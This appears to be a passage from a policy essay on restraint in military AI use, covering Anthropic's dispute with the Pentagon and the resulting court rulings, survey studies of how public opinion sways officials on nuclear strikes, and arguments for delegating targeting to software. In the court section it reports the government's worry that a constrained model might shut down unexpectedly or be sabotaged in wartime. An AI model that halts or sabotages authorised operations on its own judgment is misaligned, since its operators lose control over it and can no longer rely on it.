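A company can refuse to let a government use its product for a particular purpose, and may be able to enforce the refusal if its software runs on servers it controls. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the US military's use of its Claude models in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of negotiations failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

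Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The timing shows how quickly the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. It doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed to everything Anthropic had refused, since OpenAI's contract may contain limits of its own.

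The courts disagreed about whether the government could punish Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She struck down one of the designations and blocked President Trump's ban on government use of Anthropic's products and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop dealing with the company. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably designated a company that refused such uses, and rejected its retaliation claim. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the decision.

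The judges also disagreed about what a supplier with objections might do in a war. Lin saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The appeals court majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Government lawyers had argued before Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware. A military planner has good reason to fear a weapon that might stop working in battle. But if the government treats any built-in limit as a danger, suppliers will have a strong incentive to sell models without limits.

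Lin's ruling would still have left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Similarly, after protests by its employees, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but other companies continued the work.

Suppliers can stop an order only if every company able to do the job refuses, whereas an irreplaceable officer can stop it alone. If four companies could each do the job, and each independently had a one-half chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is 1 in 16. A supplier has more power once a military has built its procedures around its product, because a replacement takes time to install and test.

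Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons may also be temporary, because the company says AI is not yet reliable enough for them. Many Americans gave up a similar objection when they read that the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes. Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance rests instead on people's rights.

### Public pressure

Voters can remove a government only at an election, but officials may respond to public opinion much sooner. If elites are more restrained than the public, public pressure could weaken that restraint. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of American soldiers expected to die, so the pressure to use extreme means would probably be greatest when a war was going badly.

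Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, tested whether such pressure works on elites. They surveyed British parliamentarians and American and British government employees in policy roles, and varied the level of public support reported for nuclear strikes in three scenarios, including one in which Iran had carried out a chemical attack. Participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear response were significantly more likely to endorse one, and to think their country would launch one.

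In another scenario, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. Peace Research Center Prague reports that public opinion influenced British government employees but had no significant effect on American ones or on British parliamentarians. In the third scenario, a conflict between India and Pakistan, all the groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public supported them.

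Sukin infers in Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making* that strategy and military doctrine may dominate once someone has broken the nuclear taboo, leaving the public unable to restrain its leaders. That is plausible, but the study might have had too few American officials and parliamentarians to detect a moderate effect, and public opinion did influence one of the three groups.

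Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article “Atomic Responsiveness”* presents a critique of the study by Florian Eblenkamp of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and a reply by Stephen Herzog, one of the study's four authors. In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) discusses the research design and what public opinion means for restraint, and argues for keeping analysis separate from advocacy.

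The finding can support opposite political conclusions. A campaigner could use it to argue that persuading the public will restrain governments, while a hawk could argue that a president with popular backing need not worry about reluctant officials. Smetana and colleagues describe public opinion as both an enabling and a constraining force. Their result gives reason to doubt that elites would stay restrained if the public strongly demanded a first strike, although being somewhat more willing to endorse a strike in a survey is very different from ordering one.

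Earlier research on conventional force supports the same conclusion. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Knesset were more willing to use military force when the public was in favour, because they feared the political consequences of defying it. None of the studies described here includes an equivalent test for autonomous weapons. Researchers could tell parliamentarians either that most voters want software that selects targets or that most oppose it, and then ask whether they would allow it.

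In such an experiment, the researchers tell participants what the public thinks. Real officials have to find out or guess, and those who work on foreign policy guess badly. Kertzer and colleagues use a simple model of how people estimate a group's opinion:

Estimate = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype of the group

D is how similar the person feels to the group, from 0 to 1. The more similar people feel to a group, the more they assume it shares their views and the less they rely on a stereotype. Kertzer and colleagues found that stereotypes mattered more in foreign policy and led elites to exaggerate how much the public disagreed with them.

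Suppose an official's own support for autonomous targeting is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. She feels little in common with ordinary voters (D = 0.25) and imagines their support is 70. Her estimate of public support is then 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 70 = 57.5. If the true figure is 40, she may give in to a public demand that doesn't exist.

Kertzer and colleagues measured a stereotype of the public as isolationist, which doesn't show what elites believe voters think about weapons. An official who considers voters unwilling to make sacrifices abroad might assume they would welcome machines that keep soldiers out of danger. Another might think the same voters would punish any government that sent autonomous weapons overseas. Polls may not correct either belief, since elites have misjudged the public on many subjects that pollsters regularly ask about.

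### Officers who want delegation

Delegation is sometimes the more humane choice, and some officers might support it for reasons their critics share. It is easiest to justify in missile defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 10 kilometres in about 33 seconds. If eight arrive together and an officer needs 10 seconds to judge each one, the officer can deal with only three. Insisting on personal approval would risk the crew's lives for very little benefit to anyone else, since a missile carries no civilians.

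Attacks on land are harder to judge, but the wish to protect soldiers is still strong. A commander who has written to the families of dead pilots may see refusing to use autonomous aircraft as a failure of duty.

Officers who care most about civilians could support delegation too. Suppose that human crews wrongly hit civilians in 4 of every 100 strikes and software does so in 2. Over 1,000 strikes, keeping the crews in charge would cause 20 more mistaken attacks. The argument depends on whether these error rates hold where the military uses the software. They may not if the enemy changes its vehicles, or if the military tested the software in empty desert and is fighting in a city. Lower error rates could also lead commanders to order more strikes. If the number of strikes doubled to 2,000, the software would hit civilians 40 times, the same total as the crews in 1,000 strikes.

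Advocates of nuclear automation make a similar argument, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders too little time to respond, the advocates say, so an automated system would help guarantee retaliation and deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz also report that nearly all scholars see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use. Speed can prevent errors, but it can also make them worse. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, before people could intervene. The market recovered, whereas deaths from a mistaken air strike are irreversible.

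An officer who accepts delegation for good reasons may find it hard to reverse later. Analysts who no longer choose targets lose practice, and the military may move them to other work or stop training their successors. If the software then began to fail during a war, a commander could still order people to take over, but too few of them might know how.
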